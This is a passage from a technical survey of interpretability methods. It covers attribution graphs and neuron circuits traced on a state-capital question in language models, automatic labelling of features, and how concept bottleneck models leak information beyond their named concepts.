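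The simplified diagrams that people read leave out more than these scores suggest. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score their simplified diagrams, because these often omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem". In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) scored a public diagram of how another model, Gemma-2-2B, answers the Dallas question. Its 21 features, which a person had selected and grouped, had a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30, which means that less than a third of the influence on the answer ran through those features.

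### Does the original model work the same way?

Even a graph with no error terms would describe the replacement model, which might compute the same outputs as the original in a different way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder may rely on shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar inputs. One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the MLP's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the input.

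Cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent how a model reaches its answer because they combine repeated steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. In the cross-layer graph, a few early features produced the same effect in one step. That graph is easier to read, but it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model builds up the answer gradually.

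Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the original model's behavior. The predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. They also made the same changes to the corrected replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

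Some of the checks in published examples can't fail. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the model's activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effects on features before that layer are bound to agree with the direct links in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which this procedure doesn't guarantee. Those tests are still coarse, because the researchers usually change whole groups of features and choose the layer at which the change has the largest effect.

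Freezing attention also leaves out why the model drew on one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph attributed the answer to features that respond to text following "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, which is what most people would want explained.

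Graphs normally show only active features, so they can also miss why a model made a decision when it depends on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were off.

### Tracing circuits in the model's own neurons

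A circuit made of the original neurons needs no trained replacement and has no error terms. Researchers had largely avoided such circuits because they expected them to involve too many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) shows that this expectation came partly from what earlier comparisons had measured. Those comparisons used the numbers in an MLP's output, each of which mixes the activations of many neurons. Circuits built from the activations themselves, before mixing, were about 100 times smaller.

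Arora and colleagues also changed how they calculate each neuron's contribution. Their method, *RelP*, is a version of gradient times activation. Before calculating the gradient, it treats most nonlinear steps as multiplication by fixed numbers. Wherever the model multiplies two varying quantities, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting their product twice. For example, the product of 2 and 3 is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 6 each time, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6. The simplification affects only the choice of neurons, since they tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

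They compared neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers chose circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 others. If *m* is the lead of the right verb form over the wrong one, a circuit's faithfulness is

(*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with all units ablated) / (*m* in the full model − *m* with all units ablated).

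Here, ablation sets a unit to its average activation. A second test ablates the circuit and leaves the other units intact, which should remove most of the lead. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and one of about 200 scored almost perfectly on both tests. The tests of neuron circuits ablated only MLP neurons and left the attention heads working, so the model needs more than those 200 neurons for the task.

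SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when the researchers used integrated gradients, but using RelP eliminated this difference for SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The SAE circuits could also include error terms, which nobody can label. The main findings held when the researchers selected units without using matched pairs of sentences. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in tests with integrated gradients on two Gemma 2 models.

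Finding the links was harder than finding the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links (10% of the candidates) to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%, and a diagram with that many links would be too large for anyone to read.

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large contributions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked 23 whose labels seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, which had only two neurons, made the model name the capitals of other states.

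Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of 50 questions about state capitals. This is what you would expect if the model had completed the first step and failed at the second.

These results support the two-step account in a different model and without a transcoder. The match with Anthropic's categories is weaker evidence, because Arora and colleagues already knew those categories when they selected and grouped the neurons. They also discarded 91% of the neurons they traced and chose the multiplier for each group. The near-perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement therefore doesn't apply to the 23 neurons in the diagram. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar gap in earlier work on SAE circuits, where the circuits the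 researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

### Circuits with the right units and the wrong labels

Perturbing a group of units doesn't test every word of its label. If someone renamed the "Texas" group "southern states", suppressing it would have the same effect on the answer. The label needs separate evidence, especially when a program wrote it.

The subject-verb circuit contains several neurons with odd automatic labels. One of the most influential neurons just before the verb is labeled as responding to certain names. When Arora and colleagues read the texts that activated it, they saw that it fired at the end of phrases that join two nouns, such as "Chen and Sandino". Such phrases take a plural verb, so the neuron's role in the circuit makes sense. A user who saw only the label might wrongly conclude that the model was choosing verbs based on people's names.

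People make similar mistakes when they label features. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, and at first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they plotted its activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it fired when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. It wouldn't fire on 12 + 13, even though 25 ends in 5. They caught the mistake because they could check every pair, and they expect labels to be less reliable on subjects where nobody can check every input.

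A feature can also play different roles in ordinary text and in a particular answer. Goodfire traced how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should end in a later year. In ordinary text, one feature fired most strongly before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". In this task, it promoted even numbers after odd ones. Goodfire suggests that the feature represents opposites in general, but neither set of examples alone would have led to that label. Goodfire also found features that promote later years, but its overall account was less clean than the circuit of neurons that earlier researchers had found for this task.

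Many recent labeling methods therefore use both the texts that activate a feature and the words the feature promotes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives a language model five texts that activate the feature, along with the words the feature most promotes and suppresses.

*ADAG* labels what activates a group of neurons separately from the group's effect on the answer. It compared its labels with an expert's for eight groups in the Dallas circuit. As in OpenAI's method, each label's score was the correlation between the real measurements and those a language model predicted from the label. For what activates a group, the expert's labels averaged 0.779 and the automatic labels averaged 0.774. For the effect on the answer, the expert's labels averaged 0.648 and the automatic labels averaged 0.812. The automatic labels had an advantage because the program wrote 20 for each group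 and kept the one that scored best.

*ADAG* also grouped the neurons automatically into 64 clusters and tested the clusters on the Dallas question. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster labeled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off most of the other clusters one at a time had little effect, which may mean that they didn't matter or that others compensated for their loss.

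The same study shows a problem with labels that can arise when nobody knows the circuit in advance. Given one prompt, the model gave dangerous advice about taking leftover pills in 28% of its answers, but in none after the researchers switched off a cluster labeled "urgent medication reminders". They concluded that the cluster seems to be involved in following instructions in general, so its label was misleading even though the cluster did affect the answers.

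### Testing automatic groups with probe prompts

Sorting the features in one graph by hand can take an experienced researcher about two hours. Birardi and Paulo automated this with *probe prompting*. A language model writes four or five sentences about the concepts in the original prompt, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and the method records how each feature responds to them. Fixed rules then give each feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, detecting a family of related words, responding to a relationship, or promoting a word that comes next. Features with the same role and name form a group.

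Testing a feature on additional prompts can correct a label based on a single prompt. In the Dallas prompt, one feature in Gemma-2-2B was most active on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. In the other prompts, it also fired on "the" and "as", usually shortly before "capital", so the rules labeled it "Say (capital)".

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect the model's answer. For example, they suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital, activated those for Minnesota and its capital, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "Indianapolis" to "Saint Paul". They compared the results with two controls. One used the same number of random features from the same layers, and the other used the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels.

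A person had labeled only the Dallas graph, so the comparison with human groups used Austin as the new answer for each of the other 49 states:

| Features activated | Answers changed to "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 |
| Most influential features | 6 of 49 |
| Random features | 0 of 49 |

The automatic groups did about as well as the human ones, but the test compares them on only half of each swap. The features to suppress always came from automatic groups, because no human groups existed for the other states. The automatic groups also contained far more features, 458 in the Dallas graph compared with 21 in the human groups.

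Results on other kinds of facts varied widely:

| Question | Swaps tried | Automatic groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

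The automatic groups beat both controls every time, which is good evidence that the groups' names carry information about what the features do. Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the failures on paintings come from the groups, the graphs or the transcoder.

The controls also show that redirecting an answer is a better test than removing it. In three of the four sets of questions, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled groups did, so a researcher who checked only whether "Indianapolis" disappeared would have concluded that the random features were better.

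However, a successful swap doesn't show that the model reasons in two steps. The researchers tried changing the features for the city, the state and the capital in every combination, searched for a strength that worked, and counted a success if any attempt did. Activating features that promote "Austin" could produce that answer without involving "Texas". To test the intermediate step, a researcher would have to change only the state features and look at that result separately.

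Birardi and Paulo list several other limits. They tested one model, in English, on questions that require two facts. They didn't compare their grouping method with another or measure how sensitive the results are to the thresholds in their rules. The graphs held attention fixed while the swaps let it change, which may explain some of the failures.

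## Detecting leakage in concept bottleneck models

For the Dallas circuit, researchers had to work out after training what each group of neurons stood for. The designer of a concept bottleneck model chooses the names first and trains one unit to match each. Nobody then has to search for the units behind an explanation such as "it said crow because the wings are black", but the explanation depends on the assumption that the "black wings" unit carries information about black wings and nothing else.

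### How a bottleneck model works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) divides a network into two parts. The *concept predictor*, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, and produces one score for each concept. The *label predictor*, *f*, computes the decision from those scores alone, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Designers can convert an existing network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and penalizing wrong concept scores during training.

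Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One model graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The other sorted 11,788 photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing color and beak shape. They trained each model in three ways:

- **Independently.** The concept predictor learns to match the concept labels, and the label predictor learns from the true concept values. The two parts first work together when someone uses the model.
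- **In sequence.** The concept predictor learns first. The label predictor then learns from its scores.
- **Jointly.** Both parts learn at once by minimizing the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. The number λ sets how much concept errors matter compared with errors in the final decision.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
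| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

In independent training, the label predictor learns from perfect concept values but then has to work with imperfect ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this built-in weakness as a mismatch between training and use.

All three versions are appealing because the decision depends on the photograph "entirely through the bottleneck", as Koh and colleagues put it, so the explanation is part of the computation rather than added afterward. Koh and colleagues took low concept error as a sign that the units match their names. However, concept error only measures whether a score predicts the concept correctly, and a score can do that while also carrying other information.

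### Two species with black wings

Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common bird species, A and B, which both have black wings. Its "black wings" score is 0.91 for every photograph of species A and 0.99 for every photograph of species B. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, so concept accuracy is 100%. But a label predictor with a cutoff at 0.95 can identify the species from this score every time.

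"The model predicted species B because the wings are black" would then be a bad explanation, since species A has black wings too. The real reason is whatever made the score higher for species B, which might be a longer beak or a forest in the background. When a concept's score carries information about other features like these, it is called *leakage*.

Information theory can measure how much leaks. The *entropy* *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y*, here the species, and two equally likely species have an entropy of one bit. *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know *C*, here whether the wings are really black. The *mutual information* between them is the difference:

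*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*).

Knowing that the wings are black leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the species, so *I*(*C*; *Y*) = 1 − 1 = 0. Knowing the model's score, *Ĉ*, leaves no uncertainty, so *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) = 1 − 0 = 1. The score therefore contains one bit of information about the species that the concept does not.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses this notation to define two forms of leakage for a concept *i*:

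- **Task leakage:** the score contains more information about the decision than the true concept does, or *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Y*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Y*).
- **Inter-concept leakage:** the score contains more information about another concept *j* than the true concept does, or *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Cⱼ*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Cⱼ*).

If only species B has a long beak, the wing score has both forms of leakage, because it also carries one bit of information about the beak. An explanation could then attribute the beak's contribution to the wings, even if the model has a separate "long beak" unit.

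Both definitions compare total information, so a loss of relevant information can hide a leak. If the true concept carries 0.5 bits about the species, a score that lost those 0.5 bits and gained 0.5 bits about the species from the background would show no task leakage.

### Why scores leak

Leakage occurs partly because most bottleneck models pass the label predictor *soft* scores, such as probabilities. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) contrasts these with *hard* scores, which a cutoff has turned into yes or no. A hard score carries at most one bit, but a soft score can take any value in a range. The label predictor can also easily exploit small differences between probabilities. In the sequential and joint bird models, it received each score before conversion to a probability, on a scale where 0.91 becomes 2.3 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. With a weight of 5 and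 a suitable constant, it could turn that gap into 99.7% confidence in the right species.

Joint training encourages such gaps. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If the "black wings" score is 0.99 for both species, the average concept loss is 0.010. Lowering the score to 0.91 for species A raises that average to 0.052, but the task loss falls from 0.693, the loss from guessing between two species, to 0.003. Leaking therefore lowers the combined loss whenever λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 16. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for birds.

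The gain is so large in this example because the concept set is incomplete. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept set as incomplete when *H*(*Y* | *C*) > 0, meaning the true concepts leave some uncertainty about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete sets are normal, because concept labels are expensive and designers can't foresee every concept they will need. Some designers compensate by adding a connection that carries unnamed information around the bottleneck, which Espinosa Zarlenga also counts as a source of leakage.

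### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage by training knee X-ray models with only one concept each in the bottleneck and comparing them with a *concept oracle*, a label predictor that receives the concept's true value. A model that used only the concept should do no better than the oracle.

| Source of the concept values | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
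|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values (oracle) | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a model with one concept did almost as well as a model with ten, and the choice of concept hardly mattered. The single concept score must have contained a lot of information about the arthritis grade beyond the concept itself. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only way to get the promised benefits of bottleneck models.

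But their figures suggest that independent training doesn't fully prevent leakage either. For six of the ten concepts, the independent model slightly outperformed the oracle, although both used the same label predictor. Its concept scores must have contained something useful that the radiologists' labels lacked. This extra information may have been harmless detail, such as the size of a bone spur within its grade.

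Leakage also distorts the concept contributions in a local explanation. On the bird task, Margeloiu and colleagues used integrated gradients to calculate how important each concept was to the decision, then compared the results with the oracle's. The *R*² between them, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. Leakage may also partly explain why Ramaswamy and colleagues could reproduce so few of a bird model's predictions from the true concept values.

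Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can leak information about the task even when the concept predictor was not trained on it. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both concepts were false for every image. They then trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true concepts contain no information about whether these digits are odd or even, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

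The scores leaked because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and different digits lie at different distances. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone could distinguish odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. Sequential training removes the incentive to leak, but a soft score can still contain information beyond the concept it was trained to predict.

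In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues tested an incomplete concept set. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and labeled each example yes if at least two of the concepts were yes. They then trained a joint model with units for only two of the concepts and scored it by how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. The true values of two concepts determine the label when they agree but leave yes and no equally likely when they differ, so the best possible score from those values alone is 0.875. The model scored 0.999. Each of its two units could also predict the missing concept, with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

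Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabeled unit for the missing concept, but this didn't solve the problem. The unit didn't reliably learn that concept, and it sometimes picked up information about the two named ones. The researchers also tested *concept whitening*, which makes the concept units uncorrelated. This failed too, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

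### Passing on only yes or no

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposed keeping hard scores and recovering the accuracy lost by using them. In its example, a classifier has the concepts "fur" and "tail", which don't distinguish cats from dogs because both animals have them. With soft scores, the concept predictor can make "fur" slightly more likely for cats and "tail" slightly more likely for dogs, and the label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores. With hard scores, both concepts are "yes" for both animals. In the bird example, a cutoff at 0.5 would likewise turn 0.91 and 0.99 into the same answer and remove the leaked bit.

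Havasi and colleagues trace the lost accuracy to two causes and offer a remedy for each. One cause is an incomplete concept set, which they address by adding a *side channel*, a few extra yes-or-no units without names. Users can switch it off when they need a decision based only on named concepts. When it is on, part of the explanation is again unnamed, like the 4.0 points in the bedroom example, but the model keeps that part separate from the named concepts.

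The other cause of leakage is that an ordinary concept predictor treats concepts as unrelated, so it may give some probability to an animal having both fur and scales. An *autoregressive* predictor remedies this by predicting concepts one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account.

Havasi and colleagues also measure how complete a concept set is by dividing *I*(*Y*; *C*) by *I*(*Y*; *C*, *X*), where *X* is the input. If a photograph and its concepts together contain four bits about the species, and the concepts alone contain three, the result is 0.75. A low value indicates that a model could improve its predictions by leaking information about the input through its concept scores. A high value doesn't rule out leakage, because the calculation uses the true concepts rather than the model's scores.

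Hard scores reduce leakage but don't rule it out. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless, random hard concepts captured more about the digit images than they had expected. A hard score for a real concept can leak only through its mistakes, because a score that always equals the true value contains no other information. For example, a bird model with a concept error of 3.4% gets about four of its 112 concepts wrong in each photograph, and which ones may depend on the species. A checker can test this by trying to predict the species from the errors.

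### Whether the score depends on the right part of the image

A concept score can also be correct for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the pixels that influenced each bird concept. With both joint and independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. However, Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that the mapping methods may be unsuited to bottleneck models.

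Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the same thing by changing the images. A model respects *locality* if each concept score depends only on the part of the image needed to recognize that concept. They used three tests:

1. Keep that part fixed and search for the change elsewhere that moves the score most.
2. Among real images in which the concept has the same true value, find the one whose score differs most.
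3. Cover the relevant part, then cover a part that belongs to another concept, and compare the effects on the score.

The first test used simple pictures of triangles and squares in fixed positions. Each shape was chosen independently, so one shape gave no clue about another. The models identified every shape correctly, yet optimized changes outside the relevant area could move a score by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In networks with seven layers, they could move it by more than 0.9. Such changes may never occur in real pictures, so this result is better evidence of what a model could respond to than of how it ordinarily decides.

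The third test is closer to normal use. Covering the relevant part of a bird changed the concept score by 0.113 on average, and covering an irrelevant part changed it by 0.107. For objects in everyday scenes, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095. In one photograph, covering the tail didn't change the model's prediction of the tail's color, apparently because the prediction was based on the head or body.

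Koh and colleagues' labeling method may encourage this. They gave all birds of a species the same concept values, by majority vote, so a photograph can be labeled "black tail" even if a branch hides the tail. A concept predictor can then do well by recognizing the species first and inferring the tail color from it, which reverses the order the explanation implies. More varied training data helped in the second test. When Raman and colleagues trained on half the available combinations of concepts instead of a quarter, the largest differences in score shrank to 0.06 for the simple shapes and 0.14 for birds and everyday scenes.

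Newer designs can look better on these tests than they are. A *concept embedding model* represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one. In bird images, covering the relevant part changed its scores by only 0.035, and covering an irrelevant part changed them by 0.034. A small change from covering an irrelevant part is a good sign only if covering the relevant part changes the score much more, because a "tail color" score that barely changes when the tail is covered doesn't depend much on the tail.

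Locality tests, which check whether a concept's score depends on the right part of the image, can't replace tests for leakage. If the difference between a wing score of 0.91 and one of 0.99 came from the wing's texture, the score would pass the locality test and still reveal the species. A tail color inferred from the head fails the locality test, but it leaks nothing if it always equals the true tail color.

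### Estimating leakage in bits

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate how much the scores reveal about the answer beyond what all the true concepts reveal:

*I*(*Y*; *Ĉ* | *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *Ĉ*, *C*).

Here *C* and *Ĉ* stand for the whole set of concepts and the whole set of scores. The procedure trains two new classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and one that also receives the model's scores. Each classifier's average loss on new examples estimates the remaining uncertainty about the answer. In the two-species example, the first classifier can only guess, which leaves one bit, and the second is always right, which leaves none, so the estimated leakage is one bit.

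To test the measure, Makonnen and colleagues generated data in which they controlled the leakage. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell. They were most reliable when the two classifiers were built with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. A few estimates were negative, which true leakage cannot be, and this shows how noisy the method can be. An estimate near zero may mean only that the second classifier was too weak to find the leaked information.

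Even a perfect estimate would miss some leakage between concepts. Suppose the bird model also has a "long beak" unit, and only species B has a long beak. The true concepts then identify the species, so *H*(*Y* | *C*) is zero and the measured leakage must be zero too. But the wing score still carries its bit of information about the beak, and the label predictor may still use it. The same problem could affect the bird dataset that most of this research uses. Each species in it has one fixed set of concept values, so unless two species share a set, this measure will find no leakage in any model. Testing one concept at a time can avoid this problem, for instance by checking whether the wing score helps to predict the species among birds that all have black wings.

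The measure also shows only that the scores contain extra information, not that the label predictor uses it. The concept oracle comparison can detect such use, because a model that outperforms the oracle must be using something beyond the true concepts. But a model that does worse than the oracle may also be leaking, since its concept errors can hide the benefit.

### Training a real bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the standard training objective. The objective requires each concept's representation to contain enough information to predict the concept, but does not require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective.

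Their *minimal concept bottleneck model* adds the missing requirement. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the unit toward 3 when the true answer is yes and toward −3 when it is no. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target, and a number called γ sets its strength. The model also adds random noise to the unit, which masks small differences. In the two-species example, the values 2.3 and 4.6 would both move toward 3, and the label predictor could no longer use the difference between them.

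To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images out of the concept set. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about those properties the model's representations removed, beyond what the true concepts had already removed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with the minimal model at its highest γ:

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
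|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the task was to name the shape of an object in a simple image, and the concepts contained little information about shape. The ordinary model's perfect accuracy on Shapes3D therefore came mostly from leaked information, and an explanation that listed its concepts would have left out the real basis of nearly every decision. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the penalty removed very little leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied images.

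Concept accuracy did not reveal the leakage. It was 100% for every model on the two sets of simple images, and on birds it was 96.3% for the ordinary model and 95.8% for the minimal one. Some of the leaked information was irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, the ordinary model's representations removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the orientation, which has no bearing on the object's shape.

The leakage percentages can mislead in both directions. With a low γ, the minimal model's leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, but its accuracy was 100%, so its units must still have carried the object's shape. The leakage measure covered only the colors of the floor and walls. The autoregressive model that Havasi and colleagues proposed had leakage of 18.4% but an accuracy of only 29.7%. Its representations contained extra information, but the step that turns scores into yes or no kept most of it from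 reaching the decision. A test of faithfulness should therefore measure leakage in the values that the label predictor receives.

Whether the lost accuracy is acceptable depends on what the model is for. Almudévar and colleagues regard the loss as a sign that the model relies less on information outside its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and even necessary when the concept set is incomplete.

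A designer who knew about the omitted properties and had labels for them could add them as concepts. Almudévar and colleagues therefore looked for substitutes for direct leakage measurement that need only the concept labels and the model's representations. One measures how closely the representations as a whole resemble the concept labels. The other measures whether the representations of two concepts are more closely related than the concepts themselves, as the wing score and the beak are in the two-species example. Across the five datasets, their rank correlations with measured leakage ranged in strength from 0.66 to 0.95. These measures can help a designer choose γ or compare versions of a model, but they can't establish that a particular score is free of leakage.

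## Checking bottlenecks whose concepts were named by other models

The bird models in the previous section learned from concepts that people had marked in photographs. Many newer bottlenecks instead get concept names from a language model and labels from a model such as CLIP, so there are no human labels to check the scores against. Designers tend to judge these bottlenecks by how accurately they classify images, but accuracy can be high even when the concept names are meaningless.

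### Bottlenecks without hand labeling

The methods below start with an ordinary trained network, the *backbone*, and leave it unchanged. For each image, the backbone produces a list of activations, often 512 or 2,048 of them. A new layer computes concept scores, each a weighted sum of the activations, and a final layer computes class scores from the concept scores.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, take examples of each concept from another dataset, such as Broden. For "stripes", they run 50 images with stripes and 50 without through the backbone and find the boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept's vector is perpendicular to that boundary, and an image's score is how far its activations extend in the vector's direction. If the backbone is CLIP's image model, they can skip the examples and use CLIP's vector for the word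 "stripes".

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the original model had an accuracy of 70.1%. The bottleneck reached 52.0% with 170 concepts from Broden and 60.0% with CLIP's word vectors. A hybrid version adds a second classifier that reads the backbone's activations directly, which raised accuracy with the Broden concepts to 68.0%. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that this direct connection makes the model less faithful to its bottleneck, since part of the decision no longer passes through named concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the second classifier mostly corrected mistakes, but acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

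Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the need for labeled examples with any backbone. Their method, Label-Free CBM, has four steps:

1. **List the concepts.** GPT-3 names the features that matter most for recognizing each class, the things that often appear around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters remove long names, near-duplicates, names too similar to a class, and concepts that CLIP doesn't find in the training images.
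2. **Score the images.** CLIP measures how well every concept matches every training image.
3. **Train the concept units.** Each unit learns to be active on the images to which CLIP gave high scores for its concept. Units that track those scores poorly drop out.
4. **Train the final layer.** A penalty on the weights leaves each class with only 25 to 35 concepts that affect its score.

The Label-Free model reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet with about 4,500 concepts, compared with 76.1% for the original network. To check whether the units matched their names, Oikarinen and colleagues showed paid raters each unit's name and the ten images that most activated it. Raters agreed with the name in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for neurons in the original network that CLIP-Dissect had labeled. Four of the researchers repeated the test without knowing which model each unit came from. They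 gave both models lower scores but also preferred the Label-Free units.

The comparison somewhat favors Label-Free CBM, because the method had already discarded units that didn't fit their names, while all the ordinary neurons were kept. The test also has the weaknesses described earlier for any check that uses only the images that activate a unit most strongly.

CLIP compares a text with a whole image, so a high score doesn't establish that the concept is visible in it. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) instead uses Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a text describes. A language model lists visual features for each class, and a feature counts as present in a training photograph if the detector draws a box for it with enough confidence. The method drops features that the detector never finds, which should remove names like "loud music" that appeared in Label-Free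 CBM.

The detector searches each photograph only for the features listed for that photograph's class. In a crow photograph, it looks for crow features but not finch features, and the training data record any feature that appears only on the finch list as absent.

### Random concepts

Researchers can test whether concept names matter to a model's accuracy by replacing the names with nonsense and rebuilding the model. If the rebuilt model classifies images as well as the original, the original's accuracy was no evidence that its concepts meant anything.

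Accuracy often survives because the concept scores can encode the backbone's activations. Suppose a backbone has only two activations, *x* and *y*, and two units with arbitrary weights compute *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Someone names these units "pizza" and "umbrella". Half the sum of their scores is *x*, and half the difference is *y*, so the final layer can recover both activations. If the original classifier gave "bedroom" a score of 3*x*, the new one can produce the same score as 1.5 × pizza + 1.5 × umbrella. The two contributions would add up exactly to the class score, but an explanation of "bedroom" in terms of pizza and umbrellas would be nonsense.

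Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the backbone has *d* activations and the bottleneck has *k* units with random weights, a linear final layer can imitate any linear classifier on the activations with an expected squared error of at most

λ(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖², for *k* < *d*.

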